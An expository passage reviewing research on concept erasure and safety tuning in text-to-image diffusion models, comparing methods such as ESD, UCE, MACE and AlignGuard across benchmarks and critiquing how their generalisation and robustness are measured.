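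The program finds the prototype closest to the user's prompt and, if it is close enough, uses it as a negative prompt. This is guidance rather than fine-tuning because the weights don't change, but the developer must still choose which examples represent the concept.

The table shows the percentage of pictures that Q16 flagged. TRCE is a fine-tuning method from 2025.

| Category | Original model | ESD | TRCE | Prototypes |
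|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 21.2 | 3.5 | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Harassment | 19.7 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Illegal activity | 19.4 | 16.7 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| Self-harm | 35.5 | 11.1 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| Sexual | 54.5 | 16.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Shocking | 42.1 | 16.1 | 8.2 | 10.1 |
| Violence | 40.1 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| Overall | 35.6 | 12.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

ESD reduced flagged pictures by 84% for violence but by only 14% for illegal activity, which has no typical look. Cai and colleagues copied ESD's figures from the TRCE paper, so the setup may have differed. The prototypes did much better than ESD overall, but their lead over TRCE is tiny, about 24 pictures if each of the 4,703 prompts produced one. TRCE was also better on illegal activity and shocking content. The hate figures are less reliable than the rest because Q16 missed many hateful pictures in UnsafeBench.

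The prototypes are also only as varied as the 400 prompts. If none of them describes a riot, the method is unlikely to form a prototype for riots.

### What replaces the concept, and what training protects

In *SELECT*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) tested how much the anchor matters by erasing ten concepts, from cats to the Eiffel Tower, with five types of anchor and keeping everything else the same. The table shows how far the model's response to each kind of concept fell, relative to the original model.

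| Type of anchor | Example for "cat" | Fall for the target | Fall for close neighbours | Fall for unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlaps with the target | kitten | 4.2% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Looks similar | tiger | 10.1% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| General or empty | animal | 12.9% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Sibling | raccoon | 15.5% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Unrelated | chair | 25.3% | 4.5% | 0.4% |

These percentages look small, but in another of their tests, CLIP similarity to "cat" fell by only 24% when cats had disappeared completely.

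An anchor that is too close to the target causes under-erasure. For example, a model tuned to draw kittens in place of cats still draws cats. A distant anchor removes more of the target but also damages neighbouring concepts more. Close neighbours were damaged 6 to 10 times as much as unrelated concepts, which fits the earlier derivation that an edit spreads according to similarity. Sibling anchors, which belong to the same parent class as the target but lack its defining features, gave the best ratio, with the target falling 6.8 times as much as its neighbours, compared with 5.6 times for unrelated anchors and 3.1 times for overlapping ones.

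The SELECT method asks a language model for siblings of the target concept and discards those with strong links to the target's usual context, because context can bring an erased concept back. After "blood" is erased, for example, a prompt with "red", "wound" and "stain" may still produce bloodstains. SELECT then uses the remaining sibling that fits most naturally into the original prompts as the anchor, and protects several of the others.

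Zhang and colleagues tried this with SPEED, one of the erasure methods from the celebrity test in the last section. Across nine kinds of object, a classifier still recognised the target in 35.6% of pictures when the anchor was "ground", but in 0.5% with SELECT. For synonyms and variants, the figures were 44.1% and 7.6%. The two versions also protected different concepts, so the anchor may not explain the whole difference.

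A test with celebrities isolates the effect of the anchors better because both versions protected the same 100 people. A detector recognised 24.2% of the erased celebrities when they all shared the anchor "a person", and 12.7% when each had a separate anchor. Recognition of the protected celebrities hardly changed (89.3% and 88.7%). Changing only the anchors therefore cut under-erasure by almost half.

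The anchors for nudity were "a gardener in overalls and long sleeves" and "a gardener planting flowers in a public park". The table compares them with simpler anchors in SPEED. FID measures how much pictures of everyday scenes changed.

| Anchor for nudity | Exposed body parts detected | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 265 | 40.9 |
| "A person wearing clothes" | 75 | 25.8 |
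| The two gardeners | 15 | 31.6 |

Tuning on pictures of gardeners left the fewest exposed body parts but changed ordinary pictures more than tuning on pictures of a clothed person did. The model may have started to add overalls and flower beds without being prompted to. FID can't detect this, but counting gardeners in pictures generated from unrelated prompts would.

Automatically choosing which concepts to protect becomes harder when the list of concepts to erase is long. A celebrity's closest neighbour may also be on the list, and the developer can't protect and erase the same person. Zhang and colleagues ran into this conflict when erasing 100 celebrities, so they went back to a fixed list of people to protect.

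### Preference tuning on pairs of pictures

A developer can also tune a model on pairs of safe and unsafe pictures. *AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), also known as SafetyDPO, began with the 723 harmful concepts from Latent Guard's dataset. As with Latent Guard, a language model wrote unsafe prompts and a harmless counterpart to each. The generator then made a picture for each prompt, which produced 15,690 pairs for training and 8,000 for testing.

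Training uses direct preference optimisation, a technique from language models. Let $\ell_\theta(x,u)$ be the tuned model's denoising error on picture $x$ with prompt $u$, and $\ell_0$ the same error for the original model. The loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\Bigl(-\beta\bigl[\bigl(\ell_\theta(x^S,u) - \ell_0(x^S,u)\bigr) - \bigl(\ell_\theta(x^U,u) - \ell_0(x^U,u)\bigr)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

where $x^S$ is the safe picture, $x^U$ the unsafe one, $\beta$ a constant, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. At the start both differences are 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 100. If training lowers the error on the safe picture by 0.01 and raises it on the unsafe picture by 0.01, the loss falls to 0.13. Anything the two pictures share affects both errors in much the same way, so the model mostly learns from how they differ.

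Liu and colleagues apply this loss twice to every pair, once with the unsafe prompt and once with the safe one. Applying it with the safe prompt protects the model's ability to follow harmless prompts and also improves removal. Without the safe-prompt loss, Q16 and NudeNet flagged 16% of the test pictures, compared with 7% for the full method.

The preferred picture, which serves as an anchor, also makes a large difference. Detectors flagged 21% of the pictures from a model trained to produce a black image for unsafe prompts, and 16% when the preferred picture was instead the unsafe picture with a warning sign on top.

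The full method reduced the share of flagged pictures from 51% to 7% on the test pairs. On two sets of prompts written by people, the share fell from 36% to 11% (8% in the paper's text) and from 52% to 16%. With ESD, the shares were 22%, 25% and 21% on the three sets, but the researchers gave ESD only the names of the seven categories because it collapsed when given all 723 concepts. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of the pairs from that of the training method.

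Liu and colleagues trained separate adapters on hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and illegal activity before merging them, and tested every adapter on all seven categories. Only the hate and violence adapters did better than the others on their own categories. The hate adapter cut the share of flagged pictures in the sexual category from 54% to 11%, while the sexual adapter cut it to 16%.

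This counts against a strong version of the premise, that safety tuning affects only the categories in its data. Liu and colleagues suggest that the categories share visual features, such as blood, and that the hate category may include sexual slurs. The adapters may also have learned a general shift from grim pictures to pleasant ones, because a language model wrote all the pairs in the same way. Such a shift would help little with the museum's sacred object.

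### Whose labels decide what is unsafe

AlignGuard uses no human labels. It treats every image generated from an unsafe prompt as unsafe and trains the model to avoid it. But Q16 and NudeNet flagged only about half of such images in the test set. The detectors surely missed some unsafe images, but some of the unflagged ones were probably harmless. Similar images in the training set would have been mislabeled as unsafe, causing over-erasure by teaching the model to avoid acceptable content.

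Biased labels might also change which people a tuned model draws. There is some evidence that erasure differs by gender, though it suggests the cause is the prompts more than the labels. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) observes that several methods have trouble erasing male nudity, and attributes this to Stable Diffusion's tendency to draw women when the prompt is "nudity". A method that erases the word would then mainly erase naked women.

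The detections in Pham and colleagues' experiment partly support this. NudeNet detected male genitalia 7 times in the original model's pictures, and more than 7 times for eight of the ten erased models. It detected female genitalia 18 times for the original model and at most 10 times for any erased model. Even with their varied prompts, which included "nudity man", the male count rose with three methods and fell with two. However, these counts are very small, and chests don't show the same pattern. ESD with one keyword reduced detections of exposed male chests by 64% and of female breasts by 52%.

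The claim that the choice of tuning data biases how a model depicts skin tone and culture is inferred from separate findings. Rastogi and colleagues found that raters from different demographic groups judge the same pictures differently, so a tuning set would depend on who labelled it. OpenAI's filtering of its training data made a generator draw fewer women as CEOs, so biased data selection can change who appears in pictures. Neither finding shows that tuning a finished model for safety has this effect, and there is little evidence that it does. A direct test would be to tune copies of one model on labels from different groups, then compare the people each copy draws for harmless prompts.

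### Harmless data can undo the tuning

A user may fine-tune a safety-tuned model again, for example to get a particular drawing style. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Backfires*, removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD and a similar method, SDD. They then fine-tuned the models on pictures of Pokémon, pictures from the manga *Naruto*, or drawings from Danbooru, an anime website. They had checked all these training pictures for exposed body parts. The table shows the percentage of generated pictures in which NudeNet still found exposed body parts.

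| Model | Before | After Pokémon | After *Naruto* | After Danbooru |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5 | 47.0 | 53.0 | 52.5 |
| ESD, all weights tuned | 11.5 | 17.8 | 24.3 | 40.0 |
| ESD, adapter | 4.5 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 25.3 |
| ESD, adapter detached during later tuning | 4.5 | 2.5 | 7.3 | 8.5 |
| SDD, adapter | 3.7 | 21.3 | 27.5 | 38.5 |
| SDD, adapter detached during later tuning | 3.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

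Fine-tuning the original model made it produce nudity less often, so the new pictures undid the erasure in the erased model rather than teaching it nudity. Danbooru had the strongest effect. Kim and colleagues had chosen it because its pictures are close to the border between safe and unsafe. Erased styles also returned, and after fine-tuning on any of the three datasets, pictures generated from the titles of Van Gogh's paintings looked more like his work again.

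The effect isn't universal. In a separate test, the researchers removed nudity by tuning all the weights and then trained an adapter on Pokémon. The share of pictures that a classifier labeled unsafe fell slightly, from 9.2% to 8.9%.

Nudity came back early in the fine-tuning, before the generated images had taken on the Pokémon style. Kim and colleagues suggest that the weights first move back towards their original values and only then adapt to the new training images. As evidence, they report that subtracting the Pokémon adapter from the original model partly suppressed nudity, so the adapter had apparently learned the opposite of the safety adapter.

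Their remedy is to detach the safety adapter, fine-tune the original model, and then add both changes:

$$W^* = W_0 + \Delta W_{\text{safe}} + \Delta W_{\text{new}}$$

This gives good results in the table, but whoever fine-tunes the model needs a version without the safety adapter. A company that fine-tunes models on its own servers can use that version, but a developer who publishes the weights would have to publish the unsafe version as well.

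Friedrich and colleagues later found that fine-tuning on safe images increased unsafe outputs even in models that had never been safety-tuned. Later fine-tuning can therefore both undo safety tuning and increase unsafe outputs independently of it, and a developer who tests a model only right after safety tuning will miss both effects.

### Where more variety stops helping

If narrow data causes these errors, broader data should reduce them. It does at first, but the gains in these experiments level off quickly.

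Pham and colleagues varied the number of prompts from 5 to 50, and the results stayed about the same. When they made the prompts more complex, moderate detail worked best for erasing Henry Cavill, while prompts that had him jogging across a bridge at dawn beside another man worked less well. The researchers suggest that the extra details obscure the information about Cavill. In UCE, raising the share of context in the name's embeddings from 0.1% to 10% left erasure almost unchanged, but the resemblance score for other celebrities fell from 24.4 to 13.1.

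Cai and colleagues tried 1 to 128 prototypes for sexual content. Erasure improved up to 16 prototypes, but only a little beyond that. They saw a similar pattern for shocking content.

The results for AlignGuard are harder to interpret:

| Share of the tuning data used | Pictures flagged |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
| 25% | 16% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 100% | 7% |

The model tuned on half of the data did worse than the one tuned on a tenth, although Liu and colleagues describe the results as a decline in performance with less data. Another of their tests suggests that how a developer uses varied data also matters. A single adapter trained on all seven categories left about 20% of pictures flagged on average (the paper gives 16%, which doesn't fit its category figures). The adapter trained only on hate left 14%, and the seven merged adapters left 7%.

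In all these tests, the extra data resembled what the model already had. A fiftieth prompt about Henry Cavill doing something ordinary adds little to the first five, so a plateau is unsurprising. Different kinds of prompts, such as descriptions that never mention his name, could still help, since CRCE's lists of other expressions also had some effect on wordings outside the lists.

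## How fine-tuned models do on concepts they were not tuned against

To show that safety tuning generalizes, a developer has to test the model on concepts left out of the tuning data. Latent Guard, the prompt filter with an editable list, held out 145 concepts for this purpose. Studies that fine-tune generators seldom hold out any concepts, but two recent ones come close to doing so and report good results.

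### Offensive words inside pictures

Recent generators can write legible text on signs and T-shirts, so they can also write slurs. In *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (AAAI 2026), Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues tuned three of them to stop: Stable Diffusion 3, SDXL (a larger Stable Diffusion) and DeepFloyd IF. They collected 437 offensive words, had GPT-4 suggest a harmless replacement for each, and put the words into 218 sentence templates, such as one about a panda holding a sign. For each prompt, they made two pictures that differed only in the written word. They trained the model to draw the harmless version when given the offensive prompt, changing only the few attention layers that produce text.

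One hundred of the words were held out for testing. Software read the text in each picture, and the score was the number of letters that had to be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn that text into the requested word. A higher score means a less recognisable word.

| Model | Offensive words, before | Offensive words, after | Harmless words, before | Harmless words, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
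| Stable Diffusion 3 | 1.84 | 5.47 | 2.27 | 4.34 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 1.85 | 6.57 | 1.67 | 5.45 |
| SDXL | 2.11 | 7.80 | 2.35 | 7.10 |

The tuning carried over to the held-out offensive words, which became much harder to read, but it also degraded harmless words. On SDXL, harmless words worsened by 4.75 letters and the held-out offensive words by 5.69. The training loss includes only offensive prompts, so no part of it preserves the model's ability to write harmless words.

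The difference is clearer in the user study, where recognition of offensive words fell by two thirds (from 78.7% to 26.6%) and recognition of harmless words by one third (from 83.4% to 55.4%). Misspelled offensive words, which weren't in the training data, fell furthest, from 76.4% to 11.5%. Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues interpret this as strong generalisation. It could also mean that the tuned model spells worse in general and that unusual strings of letters are affected first. Testing misspelled harmless words could have distinguished these explanations, but the user study didn't include any.

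The held-out words are also closely related to the training words, so the test covers only new members of a known class. Both sets came from one list, which the researchers split by word rather than by root. Three of the six offensive test words that the paper shows for Stable Diffusion 3 are forms of the same four-letter word, and the training set very likely contains at least one other form of it. The test sentences weren't new either. The 73,466 training prompts are exactly 337 words times 218 templates, and the 21,800 test prompts are 100 words times the same 218 templates.

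### From nudity to other kinds of harm

*SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) reports that tuning Stable Diffusion 1.4 on about 1,900 prompts for nudity and 7,100 harmless ones also made it safer on violence, hate and other harms.

They used reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several pictures for a prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score is the cosine similarity between picture and prompt in a CLIP-type model. For an unsafe prompt, this alone would reward unsafe pictures, so the program first shifts the prompt's embedding $z$:

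$$z' = \frac{z + \alpha v}{\lVert z + \alpha v \rVert}$$

The direction $v$ runs from the average embedding of three phrases describing explicit content to the average embedding of five harmless phrases, such as "a wholesome, PG-rated photo". The strength $\alpha$ is 0.5.

Suppose embeddings have two numbers, the first running from unsafe (negative) to safe (positive) and the second describing the scene. If $v = (1, 0)$, the embedding of an unsafe prompt shifts from (-0.6, 0.8) to about (-0.12, 0.99). This lowers the score of a nude picture at (-0.6, 0.8) from 1 to 0.87 and raises the score of a clothed picture of the same scene at (0, 1) from 0.80 to 0.99, so training favours the clothed picture.

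The test used 4,703 prompts in seven categories. The table gives the percentage of pictures that Q16 flagged. The last column is for a variant that used only the unsafe phrases.

| Category | Original model | Tuned model | Fall | Tuned with unsafe phrases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 60.2 | 11.6 | 81% | 27.2 |
| Shocking | 59.5 | 14.6 | 75% | 26.2 |
| Self-harm | 47.9 | 15.9 | 67% | 36.8 |
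| Hate | 44.2 | 16.0 | 64% | 30.7 |
| Violence | 46.3 | 17.3 | 63% | 32.0 |
| Illegal activity | 40.0 | 26.0 | 35% | 40.4 |
| Harassment | 37.5 | 25.1 | 33% | 39.6 |
| Overall | 48.9 | 18.1 | 63% | 33.4 |

This is the best evidence so far that tuning on one category can reduce unsafe output in others, and it agrees with the AlignGuard experiment in which an adapter trained on hate also reduced sexual content. But illegal activity and harassment, which have no typical look, fell only about half as much as violence and hate.

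However, the other categories aren't entirely new to the model. The training prompts concern nudity, but "PG-rated" also rules out gore. Without the harmless phrases (last column), the model did even better on nudity (NudeNet found 15 exposed body parts, compared with 31 for the main version and 646 for the original) but much worse on everything else. On harassment and illegal activity, it was slightly worse than the original model. Much of the improvement on other categories seems to come from a training target that already represented harmlessness in general.

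The reward and Q16 are both built on CLIP-type models, so an image may score well on both because the models share errors rather than because it is safe. The paper's comparison with AlignGuard is also unreliable, since it gives AlignGuard an overall rate of 19.8%, lower than every category rate it lists for that method (20.7% to 33.3%).

This test covers only the usual categories of harm. A photograph of the museum's sacred object would already be rated PG, so this kind of tuning does not train the model to avoid it.

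### Descriptions that leave out the name

Wei and colleagues used their EMMA benchmark to test models with erased concepts on prompts that describe a concept without naming it. ChatGPT wrote ten synonyms, five short descriptions and five long ones for each concept where these made sense, and people checked that the descriptions fit. The models generated 30 pictures per prompt, and a classifier was used to detect the concept in them.

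The table shows the percentage of pictures in which an erased everyday object, such as a dog or a bicycle, still appeared. These figures are 100 minus the paper's erasure scores.

| Method | Name | Synonym | Short description | Long description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.3 | 59.1 | 70.7 | 76.8 |
| Concept Ablation | 83.5 | 59.4 | 74.3 | 78.8 |
| ESD | 10.3 | 17.9 | 32.4 | 38.3 |
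| UCE | 17.4 | 19.9 | 22.0 | 26.2 |
| MACE | 1.4 | 9.5 | 23.6 | 29.5 |

MACE removed nearly every object that the prompt named, but with long descriptions the object still appeared in 29.5% of pictures. Relative to the original model, that is a fall of 98.5% for names and 62% for long descriptions. For ESD the falls are 89% and 50%. UCE is weaker on names but has the smallest gap, with falls of 82% and 66%. (Concept Ablation barely worked on objects here even when the prompt named them, so its row says little about reach.)

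Erasure also affects descriptions it wasn't tuned against, removing between half and two thirds of what the original model would have drawn. This is a substantial reduction, but an operator still couldn't use it to guarantee "no dogs". The Mario test in Diversified Unlearning fits this pattern, since training on varied prompts helped least when the user left out the name.

The gap is wider for unsafe content. MACE cut the original model's rate by 65% when prompts used the category's name, but by only 12% when they used long descriptions, from 39.4% to 34.5%.

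For celebrities, the same test shows almost nothing. The original model produced a recognisable celebrity from only 7.5% of long descriptions, so an untouched model would score 92.5% for "erasure". *Six-CD* (2024), a benchmark with six categories of unwanted concepts, notes more generally that many test prompts are ineffective. The original model wouldn't draw the forbidden concept from them anyway, so running an erased model on them is pointless. The benchmark therefore includes subsets containing only highly effective prompts. A simpler remedy is to report the original model's score for comparison, as EMMA does.

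### Members of an erased class

An administrator who forbids vehicles presumably wants the model to stop generating cars and bicycles too. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* tests this with a benchmark called SEE, which sorts 79 everyday objects into 11 classes. The paper erases the class name with each of six methods, then prompts for the members. For some of the classes, the table shows how often a picture still counted as belonging to the erased class.

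| Erased class | Original model | Most effective method | Least effective method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 95.7% | 91.6% | 95.4% |
| Animal | 92.6% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Food | 94.3% | 87.9% | 93.8% |
| Furniture | 97.0% | 89.4% | 97.0% |
| Accessory | 91.7% | 75.4% | 81.6% |
| Kitchen | 94.5% | 58.9% | 66.1% |
| Indoor | 86.0% | 57.4% | 62.2% |

Erasing the concept "vehicle" hardly affects a model's ability to draw particular vehicles. In the paper's examples, every method stops the model from drawing food when the prompt is "food" but still lets it draw a large pizza. This result is much worse than the one for descriptions, and it matters more in practice because policies usually forbid classes.

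The use of CLIP as the judge may explain some of the difference between classes. For these figures, CLIP assigned each picture one of the class names. A bicycle is a vehicle against any background, but a spoon on a blank background doesn't obviously belong to "kitchen". The lower rates for kitchen and indoor objects may therefore be due more to missing backgrounds than to missing objects.

The obvious remedy is to list a category's members and erase them all. SEE tested a version of this on single objects, erasing "couch" along with 63 variants such as "red couch" and "large couch". The models still produced couches after the whole list was erased at once. Erasing the variants one after another worked much better, though with two of the methods the models still produced something like a couch.

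This seemingly useful advice conflicts with Wu and colleagues' celebrity experiment, in which successive edits wrecked the model. After 100 edits in a row with several of the methods, a prompt for Tom Cruise produced noise instead of the intended ordinary person. A model that produces noise can't draw couches either. SEE's comparison measures only whether the target appears, so some of the apparent improvement could be general damage.

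### Combinations and unusual looks

SEE's other prompts add a size, a colour and a material to each object, as in "small red wooden car". These test combinations and, to a limited extent, unusual appearances, since a wooden car doesn't look much like the cars in most photographs. Lower is better in the first column below, and higher is better in the second.

| Method | Erased object still appears | Other concepts still appear | Erased object's attribute turns up on something else |
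|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.7% | 92.2% | 35.0% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% | 52.1% |
| RECE | 23.1% | 57.6% | 57.3% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 55.5% | 58.9% |
| SPM | 34.4% | 53.3% | 61.1% |
| ESD | 32.8% | 53.9% | 60.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% | 60.0% |

Even with the best method, the erased object appeared in nearly a quarter of the pictures. Failures increased as prompts included more attributes and as their embeddings got further from that of the erased name, as the formula for simple edits predicts. In one example, models no longer draw a bird when prompted for "a bird" but still do when prompted for a red one.

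The last column comes from prompts with two objects, such as a wooden bench and a bird. With "bench" erased, the model applied "wooden" to the bird instead. The original model makes such mistakes too, but erasure made them 17 to 26 percentage points more common.

SEE also includes a few attempts to erase a combination while keeping its parts. After erasing "blue couch", all the methods lost the blue chair as well. This suggests that it may be hard to block images of a child at a gambling machine while still allowing children and gambling machines separately, although furniture is a very different case.

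Evidence on new visual styles is even scarcer. Neither EMMA nor SEE systematically varies the medium, for example by asking a model that has had nudity erased to draw a marble statue or a cartoon bear.

### Harmless neighbours

EMMA measures over-erasure on two groups of harmless concepts, one picked at random from the target's domain and one that ChatGPT chose for similarity to the target. The table shows how often the model still drew these concepts recognisably.

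| Method | Random objects | Similar objects | Random art styles | Similar art styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.4% | 94.5% | 67.5% | 68.7% |
| ESD | 87.8% | 74.6% | 31.3% | 20.0% |
| UCE | 93.4% | 86.0% | 39.7% | 30.2% |
| MACE | 91.6% | 79.4% | 62.4% | 58.1% |

Erasing "bicycle" damages motorbikes more than it damages sofas, which is consistent with the formula. Two of the three methods badly damage art styles. Using ESD to remove one painter would also remove more than half of the others.

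The methods that suppress a concept across the widest range of prompts don't always do the most damage to neighbouring concepts. On objects, UCE was best at suppressing the target when the prompt described it at length, and it also preserved the most neighbouring concepts. ESD was worse on both. Some of the trade-off is therefore avoidable, though UCE also missed more objects when the prompt simply named them.

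Concepts can be related in ways other than looking alike. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) introduces EraseBench, which also tests paraphrases, classes and their subclasses, and pairs that tend to occur together. One of its targets is "cigarette", with "tobacco product" as the paraphrase and "lungs" as the related concept. A school that forbids smoking would want the model to stop generating tobacco products but still generate lungs for biology lessons.

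Wei and colleagues also checked whether erasure changes who appears when the prompt is just "a person". They measured how much closer these pictures were to pictures of men than to pictures of women. With ESD, the gap rose from 0.005 to between 0.007 and 0.014, depending on the domain. They report that ESD also increases ethnic bias, but the figures in their results table stay the same or fall. These differences are small, on an unfamiliar scale, and come from erasing concepts, so they provide little evidence about biased safety labels.

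### Gone, or only out of reach

If a model won't draw a dog by name but draws one from a description, it can still draw dogs, and a single success on any prompt proves this. Showing that it can't is much harder, because a thousand failed prompts don't rule out a prompt that nobody tried.

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) describes two ways erasure might work. Fine-tuning may steer the model away from a concept it can still draw, or it may destroy the model's ability to draw it. Using four kinds of probe, the paper concludes that erasure methods may work in either way, and that this explains puzzling differences between methods. Steering is more fragile, because anything that disrupts it could bring the concept back.

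Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, tried to bring concepts back from inside the network, without changing the weights or the prompt. For cats, their procedure goes roughly like this:

1. They run the original and the erased model on pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "cat" and "dog", and record the numbers inside both networks.
2. They train a sparse autoencoder on the original model's numbers. This is a small network that rewrites a long list of numbers as a mix of a few entries from a large dictionary.
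3. They pick 30 dictionary entries that respond to "cat" in the original model and respond less after erasure.
4. They add the original response back into the erased model at every denoising step, and check whether cats return in scenes they hadn't used before.

The last step amounts to

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $h$ is the list of numbers at some point in the network, $v$ the direction for "cat" and $\alpha$ a strength that stays the same for all prompts. As a control, they add an equally large set of randomly chosen entries.

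The study paired 13 concepts with six erasure methods, giving 78 combinations, 11 of which had too few usable pictures. A combination counted as recovered if a detector found the concept at least 20 percentage points more often than with the random entries, and the difference was statistically significant.

| Type of concept | Combinations tested | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 23 | 21 |
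| Nudity | 5 | 5 |
| Art styles | 19 | 5 |
| Copyrighted characters and logos | 20 | 9 |

The total of 40 out of 67 is generous because the researchers ran every combination with two rules for choosing where to intervene and counted it if either worked. Alone, the rules recovered 22 and 37. Earlier test results had also influenced some of the design, so the researchers call these results exploratory.

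They then ran a new test on cats erased with UCE, with everything fixed in advance. In the exploratory round, cats had returned in 76% of the pictures for this pair. In the new test, the detector found cats in 7 of 48 pictures, compared with none for the random entries, a difference of about 15 points that fell short of the 20-point margin. Three people judged another sample and found both a cat and the requested scene in 10 of 20 pictures, compared with 1 of 20 for the control. The effect is probably real, but its size is unknown.

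The intervention also doesn't prove that the erased model still contained the concept of a cat, because the direction $v$ comes from the original model and may supply information that the erasure had removed. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this, and they found that adding the direction can produce the concept even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. A useful control would be to add the same direction to a model that never saw a cat in training. If that model also generates cats, the method can't distinguish a hidden concept from a supplied one.

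Failing to recover a style doesn't prove that it was removed either. For Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner, the 30 entries recovered almost nothing, but a cruder direction, the average difference between the two sets of prompts, brought back their brushwork.

The evidence is better for nudity. In the Pokémon experiment, later tuning on harmless pictures undid the erasure, so much of what the model needed to draw nudity must have survived. People who deliberately try to get around concept erasure also succeed.

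### How far to trust these tests

Most of these results depend on automatic judges, which can miss a concept that is there. SEE scored the same pictures with CLIP and three vision-language models, and the four agreed closely, which is some reassurance for ordinary objects. For UCE, they found the erased object in 28.7% to 30.1% of pictures. But these objects were cars and couches, which are common in the judges' training data. The agreement doesn't show that the judges would recognise a rare sacred object, and they may well all fail on the same rare concepts.

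The benchmarks also have closed vocabularies. EMMA's detectors recognize only 2,300 celebrity faces, 129 styles and the logos of 30 brands, and SEE uses only attributes that a recognition model can verify. These benchmarks can include a concept only if somebody has already trained a detector for it, so they leave out the concepts for which an open-vocabulary control would be most useful.

Detectors can also be wrong about concepts they do recognise. Shi and colleagues show pictures with cat fur but no cat, which can get a high score for "cat". A broken model can also appear safe. When Kumar, Deria and colleagues tried a reward that only penalised similarity to unsafe prompts, the share of unsafe output fell from 0.99 to 0.018, but the model had started producing structureless images.

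Benchmarks give different results even on the same base model. After MACE erased an object from Stable Diffusion 1.4, EMMA found that 91.6% of random objects and 79.4% of similar ones survived, while SEE reports 55.5% for the concepts that were meant to be kept. SEE's prompts are harder because they add attributes, but the original model scored above 90% on both benchmarks. Results can also differ when the judge and prompts are the same. Q16 flagged 48.9% of the original model's pictures in the *SafeDiffusion-R1* test and 35.6% in the test of prototypes. Researchers often copy a method's score from one paper into another paper's table, but the scores may not be comparable.

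Some work tries to make results comparable across methods. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) compares methods on 33 concepts from six perspectives and finds that no method is best on all six. *eval-unlearn* (2026) runs different kinds of method on one base model with nine shared measures, and publishes the settings with the scores. Shared settings would make the scores comparable, but the tests would still use familiar concepts.

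One problem is that most of these tests use old base models. EMMA, SEE, *SafeDiffusion-R1* and most of the audit use Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 2022. EMMA and SEE also use version 2.1, which isn't much newer. The study of offensive words used Stable Diffusion 3, but only for text. Shi and colleagues tried their audit on the newer FLUX.1-schnell with only one concept, the English springer spaniel. The detector responded to 11 of 48 pictures with the intervention and 8 of 48 with random entries, a difference that could easily be chance.

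Erasure could look less effective on better generators. The 2022 model rarely turns a description of a celebrity into a recognisable face, which protects the celebrity even without erasure. FLUX.1 follows prompts much more closely, as the test of concept pairs showed, and would probably turn more of EMMA's descriptions into recognisable faces.
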